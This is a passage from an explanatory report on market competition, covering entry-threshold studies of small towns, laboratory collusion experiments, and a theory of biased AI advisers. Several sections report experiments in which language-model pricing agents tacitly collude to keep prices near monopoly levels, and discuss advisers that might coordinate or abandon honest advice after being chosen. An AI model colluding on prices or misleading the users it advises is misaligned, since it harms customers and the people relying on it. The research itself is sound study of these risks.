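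The 1991 study offers a likely reason. Car dealing was the only trade in which the fourth firm needed a much larger market than the pattern in other trades would suggest. Bresnahan and Reiss noticed that the fourth dealer was typically the town's second General Motors dealer, and so the first to sell the same make as an existing dealer. Until then, a buyer who wanted a General Motors car and no other had only one local seller, even in a town with three dealers.

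Differences between sellers also distort the ratios themselves. Suppose a town's second florist stocks flowers that the first doesn't, and residents respond by spending 40% more on flowers in total. Two florists may then break even in a town only twice as big, even though each makes less on every sale. The ratio is 1 and wrongly suggests that the second florist had no effect on margins. Schaumans and Verboven (2011), in *Entry and Competition in Differentiated Products Markets*, correct for this with data on sales:

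old margin / new margin = entry threshold ratio × (new total sales / old total sales),

where the margins are shares of the price and the sales are per resident. In the florists' case, the right-hand side is 1 × 1.4, so the margin has fallen by 29%.

Schaumans and Verboven applied this to seven trades in more than 800 small Belgian towns. The uncorrected ratios were close to 1, and for architects and estate agents the ratio for a second firm was below 1, which would imply that a rival weakened competition. After the correction, a second seller cut margins by at least 30% in most of the trades, while later sellers had smaller or undetectable effects. (Schaumans and Verboven seem to count a fall from 1.3 to 1 as 30%, but it is 23% of the starting value.) In bakeries, even a second seller did not significantly reduce margins. The Belgian competition authority had recently investigated the bakeries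 over concerns about price fixing.

### Markets where the third seller was not the last to matter

Not all later studies find that competition levels off at three sellers. *Entry and competition in highly concentrated banking markets* (Cetorelli, 2002) applied the method to banks in 2,257 rural US counties.

| Banks in the county | Population needed | Population per bank | Entry threshold ratio |
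|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,170 | 1,085 | – |
| 3 | 5,782 | 1,927 | 1.78 |
| 4 | 11,211 | 2,803 | 1.45 |
| 5 | 17,091 | 3,418 | 1.22 |
| 6 | 23,825 | 3,971 | 1.16 |

If the banks had been sharing a monopoly profit, the population per bank would have stayed the same as more banks entered. It nearly quadrupled between the second bank and the sixth, so Cetorelli rules out that kind of collusion even in counties with two or three banks. Cetorelli also concludes that adding another bank changes little once a county has five or six. American guidelines at the time called for closer review of bank mergers that left a market about as concentrated as one with five equal-sized banks, and Cetorelli thinks the results support a threshold near that level.

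The ratios for the fifth and sixth banks are still slightly higher than the 1.15 and 1.13 that Cournot's model gives, and in that model the fifth seller cuts the margin by a sixth. By that standard, competition among rural banks was still increasing when the sixth bank entered.

Studies of two other American services come closer to the 1991 pattern. Xiao and Orazem studied local broadband markets from 1999 to 2003, as the industry was developing, and found that entry had little competitive effect once three providers were established, according to Moeller's review in *Entry and Exit in the United States Local Daily Newspaper Industry* (2016). Schrimpf's *Market entry* (2024) summarises research on urgent care centres, which are walk-in clinics for problems that don't need a hospital. In that research the ratios decline but stay above 1, so the clinics keep some market power even when there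 are three. A nearby hospital made the clinics more competitive, so counting only clinics would have missed part of the competition they faced.

The number can also change over time in the same place. In *Market Structure in Transition*, Lábaj, Morvay and colleagues (2014) estimated thresholds for seven trades in Slovakia in 1995, 2001 and 2010, as the country moved from central planning to a market economy. A town needed 1,068 people to support its first car dealer in 1995, but only 488 in 2010. The threshold ratios moved closer to 1 in most trades, which Lábaj and colleagues attribute to lower barriers to entry and stronger competition. On this view, a second seller mattered less in 2010 because the first was already under more pressure, perhaps from people who could easily have opened a rival business.

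### How far do small towns resemble AI services?

Bresnahan and Reiss could compare 202 towns, but the leading AI developers sell to much of the world at once, so nobody can compare prices across otherwise similar markets with two, three and five developers. The case for three or so AI developers therefore has to rest on analogy, and the analogy is weak in several ways.

Developers' costs are the most obvious difference. A developer cannot recover what it spent on training a model, whereas a dentist can usually sell the chair. Newspapers were also expensive to start, and they show how large sunk costs can distort the threshold method. Moeller estimates that between 1976 and 2000, an American county needed about 15,000 people to support one local daily paper, 240,000 to support two and 837,000 to support three. The population needed per paper was therefore eight times as large with two papers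 as with one. Newcomers also struggled to win advertising from established papers, so this ratio does not mean that a second paper cut profit per reader by seven-eighths.

Moeller also finds that the simple method underestimates how large a market a new newspaper needed, because it groups new newspapers with long-established ones. A newspaper that has already paid its start-up costs can survive in a market too small to attract a new one. Similarly, an AI developer may keep selling a model as long as the price covers the cost of running it. The number of developers in the market would then be weak evidence of whether a new one could earn back its investment.

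Growth also makes the number of sellers harder to interpret. The threshold method assumes that firms enter because they can cover their costs in the current market. Collard-Wexler warns that this assumption could be very misleading for a business like search engines, where much of the value of entering comes from expected growth. AI developers that spend heavily now in the hope of a much larger market later are in a similar position. Several of them could be selling below cost today, in which case their prices would not be evidence of what the same number of sellers will charge once growth slows.

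Collard-Wexler also describes a case, due to the economist John Sutton, in which a market has only one seller because firms expect fierce competition. If two sellers would compete as in Bertrand's model, neither could recover its fixed costs, so only one will enter. A single seller therefore doesn't show that competition between two would be weak, though buyers still face a monopolist.

Competition also depends on how similar the sellers are. If AI models are near-perfect substitutes, the markets for doctors and druggists are the better guide, and a second or third developer should help customers a good deal. If one model is much better at writing software and another at reading scans, the market for car dealers is a closer comparison, and only one of five developers may be a real option for a hospital. Even then, customers who could hire a person or keep using an older model have some protection,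 much as competition from hospitals restrained the urgent care centres.

All these studies measure what buyers paid or what sellers earned, and most of the buyers could judge roughly what they were getting. In the tire survey, Bresnahan and Reiss discarded any quote in which the dealer's mileage figure differed too much from the official rating. One dealer claimed that all his tires would last 100,000 miles. The interviewer could check that claim against a government grade stamped on the tire, but AI advice seldom comes with a comparable independent grade.

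## At what number do sellers stop colluding in experiments, with people and with AI?

Human sellers who can't talk to each other usually stop colluding once there are three or four of them. AI sellers have kept prices up in groups of four and five, but the outcome has depended heavily on which model sets the prices and what information it gets. These findings come from experiments because, in real towns, differences between firms make it hard to tell whether prices fell because collusion broke down. An experimenter can hold costs and products fixed, change the number of sellers, and compare the resulting prices with what theory predicts.

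### Human sellers

In many of these experiments, participants play firms in a Cournot market. Each round they choose how much to sell, and a computer works out the price from the total. They play for cash, which gives them a reason to care about their profits. *Two are Few and Four are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2001) reviewed earlier experiments of this kind and reported new ones with two to five firms. It found some collusion with two firms. Three firms tended to sell about as much as Cournot's model predicts. Markets with four or five firms were never collusive, and some sold nearly as much as they would have if the price had equalled cost.

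Ending collusion doesn't by itself give buyers competitive terms, because sellers in Cournot's model keep a margin even without colluding. The experiments show how many sellers there must be before they stop earning more than that margin.

The number of sellers also matters when they set prices, although in Bertrand's model two are enough for competition. In Dufwenberg and Gneezy's price-setting experiment (2000), sellers competed less and earned more in pairs than in larger groups. Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021), in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, list four other price-setting studies with similar results.

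*Counterintuitive number effects in experimental oligopolies* (Orzen, 2007) compared two sellers with four in a market where theory predicts that more sellers will charge higher prices, as in Stahl's model of shoppers. When participants met new rivals at random, they couldn't build up a collusive understanding, and groups of four charged more than pairs, as predicted. When the same participants stayed together, pairs charged much more than they had under random matching, while groups of four charged about the same as before. By the end, the pairs were charging more than the groups of four. Repeated contact therefore helped two sellers collude but had almost no effect on four.

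Four sellers might collude if given more time. Most experiments last a few dozen rounds, but Friedman and colleagues found in 2015 that groups of two and three started out competing and gradually came to collude over 1,200 rounds. *From Imitation to Collusion* (Oechssler, Roomets and Roth, 2015) repeated the test with six markets of two sellers and six of four. Each round lasted four seconds. Participants didn't know how the computer calculated profits, but they could see what every rival had sold and earned in the previous round. Each additional unit cost 1 to produce.

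| | Two sellers | Four sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Average price, rounds 1–50 | 28.20 | 8.82 |
| Average price, rounds 801–1,200 | 41.45 | 12.35 |
| Cournot price | 34.00 | 20.80 |
| Monopoly price | 50.50 | 50.50 |

Three of the six pairs sustained the monopoly quantity, and the other three settled near the Cournot quantity. Only one of the six groups of four came close to the monopoly quantity, at about round 800, and it later went back to competing. In the last 400 rounds, the pairs kept 82% of the monopoly margin on average and the groups of four kept 23%. Cournot's model predicts 67% for pairs and 40% for groups of four.

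Groups of four may have competed more than Cournot's model predicts because participants could see each other's profits. All sellers in a Cournot market get the same price, so whoever sells the most earns the most, as long as the price is above cost. Participants who copy the top earner sell more, which pushes the price down. Sellers who couldn't see each other's profits might have competed less.

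#### Is it the number or the temptation?

A larger group may collude less because its members find it harder to settle on a common quantity without talking. But adding sellers also changes how much each can gain by colluding or cheating. In Hanaki and Masiliūnas's version of the usual market, each of two sellers would gain 32 points a round by colluding instead of playing the Cournot equilibrium, and could gain another 36 by cheating. With four sellers, each would gain 144 points by colluding and could gain another 225 by cheating. Cheating is therefore more tempting, relative to the gain from colluding, when there are four sellers.

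Hanaki and Masiliūnas separated the two explanations by redesigning the market so that a seller's only rival in a market of two affected its price as much as three rivals combined did in a market of four. This kept the gain from colluding at 64% of the extra gain from cheating, whether there were two, three or four sellers. Over 20 rounds, the number of sellers made no difference to average output or profit. Under the usual rules, sellers colluded more in smaller markets, as is usually found.

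This suggests that the number of sellers matters mainly because it changes the temptation to undercut. In most real markets a new seller does increase that temptation, so counting sellers is still useful. But four is not a fixed threshold, and a new seller who didn't change the other sellers' incentives might not help buyers. The redesigned markets also varied more when they had two sellers, with more choices that were very collusive or very competitive, so buyers who face two sellers may be taking a bigger risk than the averages suggest.

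These results concern sellers who could infer each other's intentions only from past choices. Sellers who can talk could propose a price, and four might then be too few to prevent collusion. In Selten's model, where firms can sign binding agreements on quotas, four firms are certain to form a cartel that includes them all.

### Two to five AI sellers

Most experiments with AI sellers use a market that Calvano and colleagues adopted in 2020 to study Q-learning, a trial-and-error method in which a program keeps updating its estimate of the profit each price leads to. Pairs of these programs learned to charge high prices, punish a rival's price cut, and then return to the high price. According to *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Calvano and colleagues found that the result held when they changed the number of firms. But Q-learning programs need long training before they price well,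 and researchers have since turned to language models, which can start pricing from a written instruction.

The sellers in this market offer slightly different products, each unit costs $1 to supply, and customers can choose to buy nothing. Since the products differ, even sellers who compete charge more than $1. The competitive benchmark is the Nash price, at which no seller could earn more in that round by changing only its own price. With two sellers, it is $1.47.

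*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested two, three, four and five sellers, all run by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Each seller's prompt included an instruction to maximise its long-run profit and up to 100 rounds of past prices, but not how demand worked. The sellers couldn't send each other messages. Each number of sellers was tested in ten runs. A run ended when all prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 rounds in a row, or after 1,000 rounds.

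Reported prices exceeded the competitive benchmark, the Nash price for two sellers, by 22% with two AI sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. The Nash price falls as sellers are added, so this benchmark is too high for groups of three or more, and the 3% figure doesn't show that five sellers are about enough to stop collusion. The table compares each group's price with the Nash price for that number of sellers, which can be calculated from the demand formula.

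| Sellers | Price reached | Nash price | Monopoly price | Excess over Nash price | Average rounds until prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | $1.92 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | $2.00 | 46% | 208 |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | $2.05 | 23% | 542 |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | $2.10 | 15% | never |

On this comparison, four sellers exceeded the competitive price by as much as two did, and five still exceeded it by 15%. The 15% is probably an underestimate, because it is based on the lowest of the five sellers' prices in the final round, not their average. Five sellers never settled on a common price within 1,000 rounds, so stable collusion had broken down, but their customers still paid slightly more than they would have paid two competing sellers.

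Customers did worse with three sellers than with two partly because the monopoly price rises too. A third product gives people another reason to buy something, so a cartel loses fewer customers at any given price and can charge more. This accounts for at most 8 cents of the 20-cent increase. The rest came from collusion itself, because the pairs stopped 12 cents short of their monopoly price while the groups of three reached theirs. The groups of three may have found $2.00 easy to settle on without talking because it is a round number, and in this market it is also the monopoly price for three sellers. If so, the peak at three is an accident of the market's numbers, and there would be no reason to expect it elsewhere.

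Other models did not show the same peak. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) ran the same kind of market for 300 rounds, with two sellers and with three. Their collusion score is 0 if sellers earn the Nash profit for that number of sellers and 1 if they earn the monopoly profit.

| Model | Score with two sellers | Score with three sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 0.36 |
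| GPT-5 | 0.56 | 0.27 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

Adding a third seller cut the score by at least half for all three models, but not to zero. The results varied a lot between runs. With one of the two prompts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.41 over three runs with a standard deviation of 0.69, so some of those runs were probably quite competitive. Most of the smaller open models that Lee and Park tested earned less than the Nash profit with either two or three sellers.

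### Groups of four and five that kept prices up

The largest test with four sellers is *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), which used the cheapest current models from four companies, with their reasoning switched off or set to the minimum. It ran each combination of models 20 times, for 200 rounds each time. The last column of the table shows the share of the gap between the Nash profit and the monopoly profit that the sellers captured. The Nash price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

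| The four sellers | Average price | Share of the gap captured |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | $1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT-5 nano | $2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | $1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | $1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% |

Four sellers were therefore far too few to prevent collusion when all of them ran on Claude or all ran on Gemini. GPT-5 nano's low profits aren't evidence that it competed, because in 14 of the 20 runs its prices drifted so far above the monopoly price that many customers stopped buying. That was worse for customers than a cartel charging the monopoly price would have been.

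The Claude sellers kept prices up in a way quite unlike the collusion in economic theory. They all opened at $2.50 in every run, cut prices for about the first 30 rounds, and then mostly stopped changing them. After that, a seller newly undercut by a rival lowered its own price in the next round only 18% of the time. Gemini sellers behaved much the same way but opened at $3.00, and in four runs they never went below that price.

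In theory, each extra seller makes undercutting more tempting. If all four sellers here charged the monopoly price, one that dropped to $1.50 would raise its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 a round. But sellers that neither look for that gain nor punish others for taking it can stay at a high price however many of them there are, which may be why the number of sellers predicts so little here.

Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.19 with three sellers in Lee and Park's market and 0.79 with four in Lee's. Both markets used the same demand formula, but Lee and Park's sellers saw the previous round's prices and reasoned step by step before answering. Lee's sellers saw a table of the last 20 rounds, carried short notes from one round to the next, and answered with extended thinking switched off. The comparison doesn't show which of these differences mattered, but together they outweighed the effect of a fourth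 seller.

Prices stayed above the competitive level even in a market where theory says two sellers are enough to bring them down to it. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), sellers offered identical goods and the cheapest took the whole market. The competitive price was about 0.11, and the highest price allowed, 0.36, was also the monopoly price. Three sellers running on Gemini 3 Flash averaged 0.26 in the last 100 rounds, as one after another restored a high price and the others undercut it. Four sellers tried and failed to raise prices early on, but from round 74 all of them charged 0.36. Four sellers can therefore reach the monopoly price in about as harsh a market as sellers could face, but these were single runs, so they don't show that four sellers are worse than three.

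*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) tested markets with up to five sellers, who chose how much to sell. In three separate experiments, GPT-4 ran five firms of different sizes. Each time, the four largest, which together held 95% of the market, sold less than their Nash quantities, and the price stayed above the competitive level. The smallest firm sold more than its Nash quantity and profited from the others' restraint. By contrast, groups of five human sellers in the experiments by Huck and colleagues never colluded.

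It may be easier to change what sellers can observe than how many of them there are. In pairs of language models, Bichler and colleagues found that hiding the rival's price, or replacing the full record of past rounds with a summary, roughly halved the excess over the Nash price. Most of the excess disappeared when the model also gave a range of prices with probabilities and revised it only every 50 rounds. Each of these figures comes from five runs that varied widely. The results fit the theory that collusion is harder when sellers can't see each other's discounts, but the effect depends on the rival. A model that couldn't see rival prices still learned from its sales that it could charge more when the other seller kept its own price high.

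### When the sellers are not alike

Real firms will buy pricing software from different companies and give it different instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* tested several such differences between two sellers. When the two sellers were identical, they charged 22% more than the Nash price.

| The two sellers | Excess over Nash price |
|---|---|
| One patient, one caring only about the current round | 10% |
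| One seeing both sellers' past prices, one seeing only its own | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program that has stopped learning | 2% |
| A 32-billion-parameter model and a 14-billion-parameter one | 21% |

The Q-learning program disrupted collusion because it didn't respond to the language model's attempt to cooperate. The language model held its price steady and wrote that it hoped to encourage cooperation, but the program kept jumping between prices, and the language model eventually cut its own price to stay competitive. Pairing a larger language model with a smaller one had almost no effect on the final price, though the pair took more than twice as long to settle. The larger model held a steady price near the start, and the smaller one gradually learned to follow.

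Some evidence of this comes from a real market. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that margins rose in places with two stations after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

However, mixing methods does not always break up collusion. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a simple rule that raised its price by one step after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. The language model matched the rule's price each round, so both made sales and the rule kept raising its price. In round 21, both reached the highest allowed price and stayed there. A predictable rival can therefore be as useful to a colluding seller as one that understands what is happening.

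Mixing models from different companies also gave uneven results. In Lee's experiment, mixed markets as a group were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. Two Gemini and two Claude sellers together captured more of the monopoly profit than four of either. Only the market with one seller from each company was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market. Half of its runs ended near the Nash outcome, and customers got 94% of the benefit they would have gained from a drop from the monopoly price to the Nash price. None of the other effects of mixing remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons Lee made, so they are too uncertain to rely on individually.

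Much seems to depend on whether at least one seller does not follow the rest. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026), two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 charged $1.73 on average when their prompt stressed profitability. Garra then added a third seller that set its price at random around $1.47 each round. Although it was not trying to undercut them, the other two lowered their prices to $1.33, below that market's Nash price of $1.38. The size of the effect is uncertain because each condition had only seven runs, and some of the fall came from adding a third product, which lowered the Nash price by 9 cents. Even so, $1.33 is far below the $2.00 that the three DeepSeek sellers reached, so one seller that ignores the others may benefit customers more than several that watch each other closely.

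Even sellers running on the same model can fail to collude if their owners set them up differently. In Bichler and colleagues' markets with three Gemini 3 Flash sellers, prices ended at or near the competitive level when one or two sellers gave a range of prices and the rest gave a single price. Again, each setup was run only once.

### Would stronger models collude in larger groups?

The tests with four or more sellers used GPT-4, a small open model, and cheaper or faster versions of newer models, none of them close to today's best. The finding that stable collusion breaks down at five sellers comes from one of the weaker of these models.

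*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* also provides the clearest sign that stronger models might collude more. When it repeated the two-seller test with GPT-5-mini, prices averaged $2.31, 57% above the Nash price. Differences between the sellers also protected customers less. A patient GPT-5-mini paired with an impatient one still charged 36% above the Nash price, and a pair with unequal access to past prices charged 42% above it. Each setup was run only five times, and none had more than two sellers.

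The GPT-5-mini pairs charged $2.31, which is 39 cents above the two-seller monopoly price of $1.92, so their high prices don't show skilful collusion. On the market's demand formula, two sellers who both charge $2.31 each earn only about 7% more than they would at the Nash price, and they could have earned far more by charging less. A better model would presumably notice this, and customers of two sellers might then pay less than GPT-5-mini charged, though still close to the monopoly price.

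Greater ability could also make collusion harder to sustain, because a better model is more likely to find that undercutting a passive rival is profitable. In an example from Bichler and colleagues, a conventional learning algorithm used its rival's prices to calculate what it would have earned at every possible price. It stayed one or two steps below a language model's high price and took 71% of the profit over 300 rounds. After about 200 rounds, the language model stopped holding its price high, and both prices fell by a lot. The Claude and Gemini sellers that stopped responding after round 30 seem vulnerable to the same strategy.

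But a seller that can see the gain from undercutting may also expect retaliation and hold back. In theory, patient sellers who reason this way can keep the monopoly price in groups much larger than five. Bichler and colleagues ran a small test of the effect of reasoning, using two sellers running on GPT-5.6 Terra. Without reasoning, both charged the highest price allowed in almost every round and split the profit equally. With reasoning switched on, the average price fell only from 0.36 to 0.34, but one seller took 96% of the profit. A second pair with reasoning, in which both sellers had the same set-up, averaged 0.29. The evidence is weak because each result comes from a single run, but it gives no reason to think that reasoning alone brings prices down to the competitive level.

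Firms can also change models, which a 200-round experiment doesn't capture. In Lee's markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, the DeepSeek sellers charged 6 cents less and earned 87% of the extra profit available to each seller, while the Gemini sellers earned 59%. A firm using Gemini might notice and switch. If every firm did, all four sellers would use DeepSeek. In Lee's markets with four DeepSeek sellers, the sellers earned only 24% of the extra profit, and half of the markets ended near the Nash price. Firms that foresaw this might keep using Gemini.

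Five AI sellers seem too few to prevent collusion when they share a model and can see each other's prices, because groups of four or five have kept prices high in several different markets. Fewer may be enough when the sellers differ in model, patience or information, but the evidence comes mostly from pairs of sellers and from small models. Nobody can yet give a number for the strongest models, and it would probably change with each new generation.

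The instructions that firms give their models could matter more than any of this. Telling GPT-5-mini sellers to avoid collusion lowered their price from $2.31 to $1.04, barely above cost. Garra's DeepSeek sellers charged $1.40 instead of $1.73 when the prompt mentioned that a lower price usually brings in more sales. So two AI sellers can be enough if their owners want them to compete. But the owners profit from high prices, and a regulator would have trouble checking each firm's prompt.

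## Can a few AI advisers with different aims do as well as one that shares yours?

Competition over advice works differently from competition over prices, because an adviser may care less about being hired than about what the client does next. A drug company that sponsors a medical AI model gains when doctors prescribe its drugs, whichever model they consulted. Collina and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a user with several biased advisers does almost as well as she would with one that fully shared her aims. Two advisers can be enough if they are biased in opposite directions, but any number can fail if they are all biased in the same direction.

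### How biases can cancel

In the model, each adviser first commits to a conversation rule, which sets its reply to anything the user might say. A developer does roughly this when it trains and releases an AI system. The user learns the rules, talks to the advisers and then acts. The advisers know something she doesn't about the state of the world, such as which drug suits a patient, and how well everyone does depends on that state and on her action.

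Let u(a, y) be the user's score, between 0 and 1, for taking action a in state y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be adviser i's score. Market alignment holds with an error of ε if there are weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c such that

−ε ≤ w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y) ≤ ε

for every action and every state. In other words, some weighted mix of the advisers' aims matches the user's aims to within ε. The constant is harmless, because adding the same amount to all of an adviser's scores doesn't change what it prefers.

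Suppose the doctor in the earlier example chooses between drugs A and B, and each is right for half of her patients. She scores 0.7 for the right drug and 0.3 for the wrong one. Adviser A, sponsored by the maker of drug A, gets her score plus 0.3 if she prescribes A, and her score minus 0.3 if she prescribes B. Adviser B has the opposite bias.

| Patient needs | Doctor prescribes | Doctor's score | Adviser A's score | Adviser B's score | Advisers' average |
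|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| A | B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B | A | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.3 |
| B | B | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

When a patient needs B, adviser A still prefers that the doctor prescribe A (0.6 against 0.4). But the average of the two advisers' scores matches the doctor's score in every row, so market alignment holds with no error.

### Why a biased adviser would offer honest advice

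The simplest theorem is about a user who, like the hospital in the earlier example, tests all the advisers and then uses only the best.

Suppose both advisers always recommend drug A. The doctor then averages 0.5, adviser A 0.8 and adviser B 0.2. If adviser B switched to honest advice, the doctor would choose adviser B, and both their scores would rise to 0.7. Adviser B could gain more by being only slightly more honest than adviser A, but adviser A could then become slightly more honest still. This resembles the price-cutting in Bertrand's model, and it stops only when the advice is fully honest.

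The general proof works by contradiction. Let V be the score the user would get from an adviser that fully shared her aims, and call that adviser's rule the ideal rule. Suppose the market is in equilibrium, meaning no adviser can gain by changing its own rule, but the user's score, s, is below V − 2ε.

1. If any one adviser switched to the ideal rule, the user would pick that adviser, because nobody else offers her as much as V. The outcome would be the same whichever adviser switched.
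2. No adviser gains by switching, so each one scores at least as much now as it would under the ideal rule.
3. Any mix of their scores with non-negative weights is therefore also at least as high now as under the ideal rule.
4. With the weights from the market alignment condition, the mix stays within ε of the user's own score, apart from the constant. It is at most s − c + ε now, and would be at least V − c − ε under the ideal rule.
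5. So s − c + ε is at least V − c − ε, which means that s is at least V − 2ε. This contradicts the starting assumption.

The user therefore loses at most twice the alignment error. She doesn't need to know the weights, and the proof doesn't depend on the number of advisers. Collina and colleagues get the same limit when she consults all the advisers together, provided a single adviser with her aims could have told her which action was best.

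### Why the mix of aims matters more than the count

A new adviser helps the user if it has an aim that the others lack. Collina and colleagues simulated markets of up to six advisers, in which advisers took turns switching to rules that both they and the user preferred. Adding a second adviser brought a significant gain in most cases. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and often better.

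One of their invented markets shows the mechanism. It has three possible states, each with a different best action, which gives the user 0.92. A compromise action gives her 0.78 in every state and gives every adviser 0.70. Each of the first three advisers gets 0.95 from the best action in one state and 0.10 from the best action in each of the other two. The results below assume that the states are equally likely and that each adviser always gives the same recommendation in the same state.

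| Advisers in the market | States in which the user takes the best action | User's average score |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1 | 0.83 |
| First and second | 2 | 0.87 |
| First, second and third | 3 | 0.92 |
| Fourth and fifth only | 0 | 0.78 |

The first adviser recommends the user's best action only in the state where it benefits from that action. The second can win her over by recommending the best action in that state and in the state where it benefits itself, and the third can add its own state in the same way. The fourth and fifth never benefit from the user's best action, so she does worse with only those two than with the first adviser alone.

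A bias that all the advisers share is worse still. Suppose 60% of the doctor's patients need a drug and the rest need only sleep, and every adviser earns a commission on any prescription. Each adviser's score is the doctor's score plus 0.3 if she prescribes a drug, or minus 0.3 if she doesn't. If they all recommend a drug for every patient, the doctor scores 0.54 instead of 0.7, while each adviser scores 0.84, the most it can get. No adviser has a reason to switch, however many advisers there are. Every mix of their aims contains the same bias, so ε is 0.3 and the theorem guarantees the doctor a score of only 0.1, which is less than the 0.3 she would get by being wrong every time.

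The number of advisers matters more when their biases are accidental. If developers all aim for the user's values but miss in random, independent ways, their errors tend to average out. Collina and colleagues derive how many advisers would then be enough, and the figures below use their formula with a 5% chance of failure.

| Size of the problem | Advisers for a loss of at most 0.2 | Advisers for a loss of at most 0.1 |
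|---|---|---|
| 2 actions, 2 states | 254 | 1,016 |
| 100 actions, 100 states | 645 | 2,580 |

These are cautious upper limits, and far fewer advisers might be enough. Two advisers with exactly opposite biases give a stronger guarantee than a thousand with random biases. The formula gives no guarantee if the models make the same mistakes.

### Do mixes of real models come closer to people's views?

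Collina and colleagues tested whether a mix of models can match someone's judgements when no single model does. In the first test, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, stood in for the user. It was prompted to act as an everyday person with common sense and scored 1,000 moral scenarios. The advisers were 100 personas made by rewording that prompt. The best weighted mix of all 100 had a mean squared error about 52% lower than that of the best single persona.

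In a second test, personas rated films, and the target was real viewers' average rating. The best mixes cut the squared error by 71% to 75%. Squaring somewhat exaggerates the gains in both tests. The typical error fell by about 31% for the moral scenarios and by 46% to 50% for the films.

The best-fitting mixes used only about 18 of the 100 personas for the moral scenarios and 26 for the films. A plain average did worse on films than the best single persona. A person who averages several models' answers might therefore gain little, even if a good mix exists.

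The moral test was fairly easy, since the personas were variations on the user's own prompt. But the results were similar when the personas had different outlooks, such as a utilitarian philosopher's and a legal analyst's. Mixes of up to nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did. A larger problem is that the theorem depends on the worst error over all actions and states, while these tests measured average error. A mix could match a doctor's judgement on nearly every case and still be badly wrong about one drug.

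### Advisers that cooperate, ignore each other or change their minds

The proof covers only whether one adviser would gain by changing its rule while the others keep theirs. In the invented market with five advisers, each would score 0.70 if they all kept recommending the compromise. Once competition has made the advice honest, three score 0.38 and two score 0.10. All five would gain by agreeing to stick to the compromise, and the user's score would fall from 0.92 to 0.78. Advisers that dealt with each other repeatedly might coordinate this way without an agreement, as AI sellers have done with prices. The simulations leave out this possibility because each adviser takes any improvement available at that moment.

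Advisers with opposed aims help only if each expects the other to expose what it hides. Collina and colleagues describe a judge who hears a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, when two-thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge's aims are the sum of the two lawyers' aims. If each lawyer acts as though the other didn't exist, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict by default. The defence lawyer truthfully identifies every innocent client but also makes half of the guilty ones look innocent. The judge acquits when the odds are even, and so decides a third of cases wrongly, which is no better than convicting everyone.

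An adviser must also keep to its rule after the user has chosen it. In the example with two drugs, adviser B scores 0.7 by being honest, but it could score 0.8 by recommending drug B to everyone once the hospital has signed a contract. Collina and colleagues think this assumption fits current models, whose weights stay fixed after release, better than it fits agents that remember past sessions and adapt.

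### How much the user has to understand

Collina and colleagues assume that the user makes optimal use of the models and draws correct conclusions from their answers. They list this assumption as one of the limitations of their work.

They also prove a result for a less calculating user, who reports her honest beliefs in each round and usually takes the action that looks best. This result requires her information and the advisers' to largely overlap, and it can require an impractical number of rounds. By their formula, it takes about 120 trillion rounds to bring the limit on her error in judging two treatments down to 0.1, with a 5% chance of failure. Real conversations may reach that accuracy much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that one of ordinary length will.

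Economists had found earlier that the listener's skill can matter more than the number of advisers. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) studied advisers who provide verifiable information and concluded that a sophisticated, well-informed decision maker may not need competition at all. Such a person treats silence as bad news, so if the advisers are drug makers, the one with the best drug publishes its results, then the one with the second-best does, and so on down. Competition is generally not enough for someone who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, although she may need to know less if the advisers' interests are strongly opposed.

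Silence is harder to interpret when an adviser might not know the answer. In *A Theoretical Analysis of the Impact of Local Market Structure*, a study for the US Federal Communications Commission, Brocas, Carrillo and Wilkie (2011) modelled two media outlets that back opposing candidates. Each outlet can report or withhold its own candidate's quality, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. If there is a 25% chance that an outlet has no information, it stays silent whenever its candidate's quality is below one-third. The opposing outlet doesn't change this, because it has no information about that candidate. In a second version, each outlet can also confuse voters about the other's reports. If confusing voters and withholding information both cost the outlets nothing, voters learn nothing.

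Brocas and colleagues find that four outlets, two on each side, can solve the problem. Outlets that share a viewpoint compete for the same audience, and in the model the more informative one wins all of it. In laboratory markets with human participants, information reached consumers better with four outlets than with two, and better still with six. If only the advisers on a given side know the facts that matter to that side, a user of AI advisers might likewise need at least two per side.

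### When each adviser knows different things

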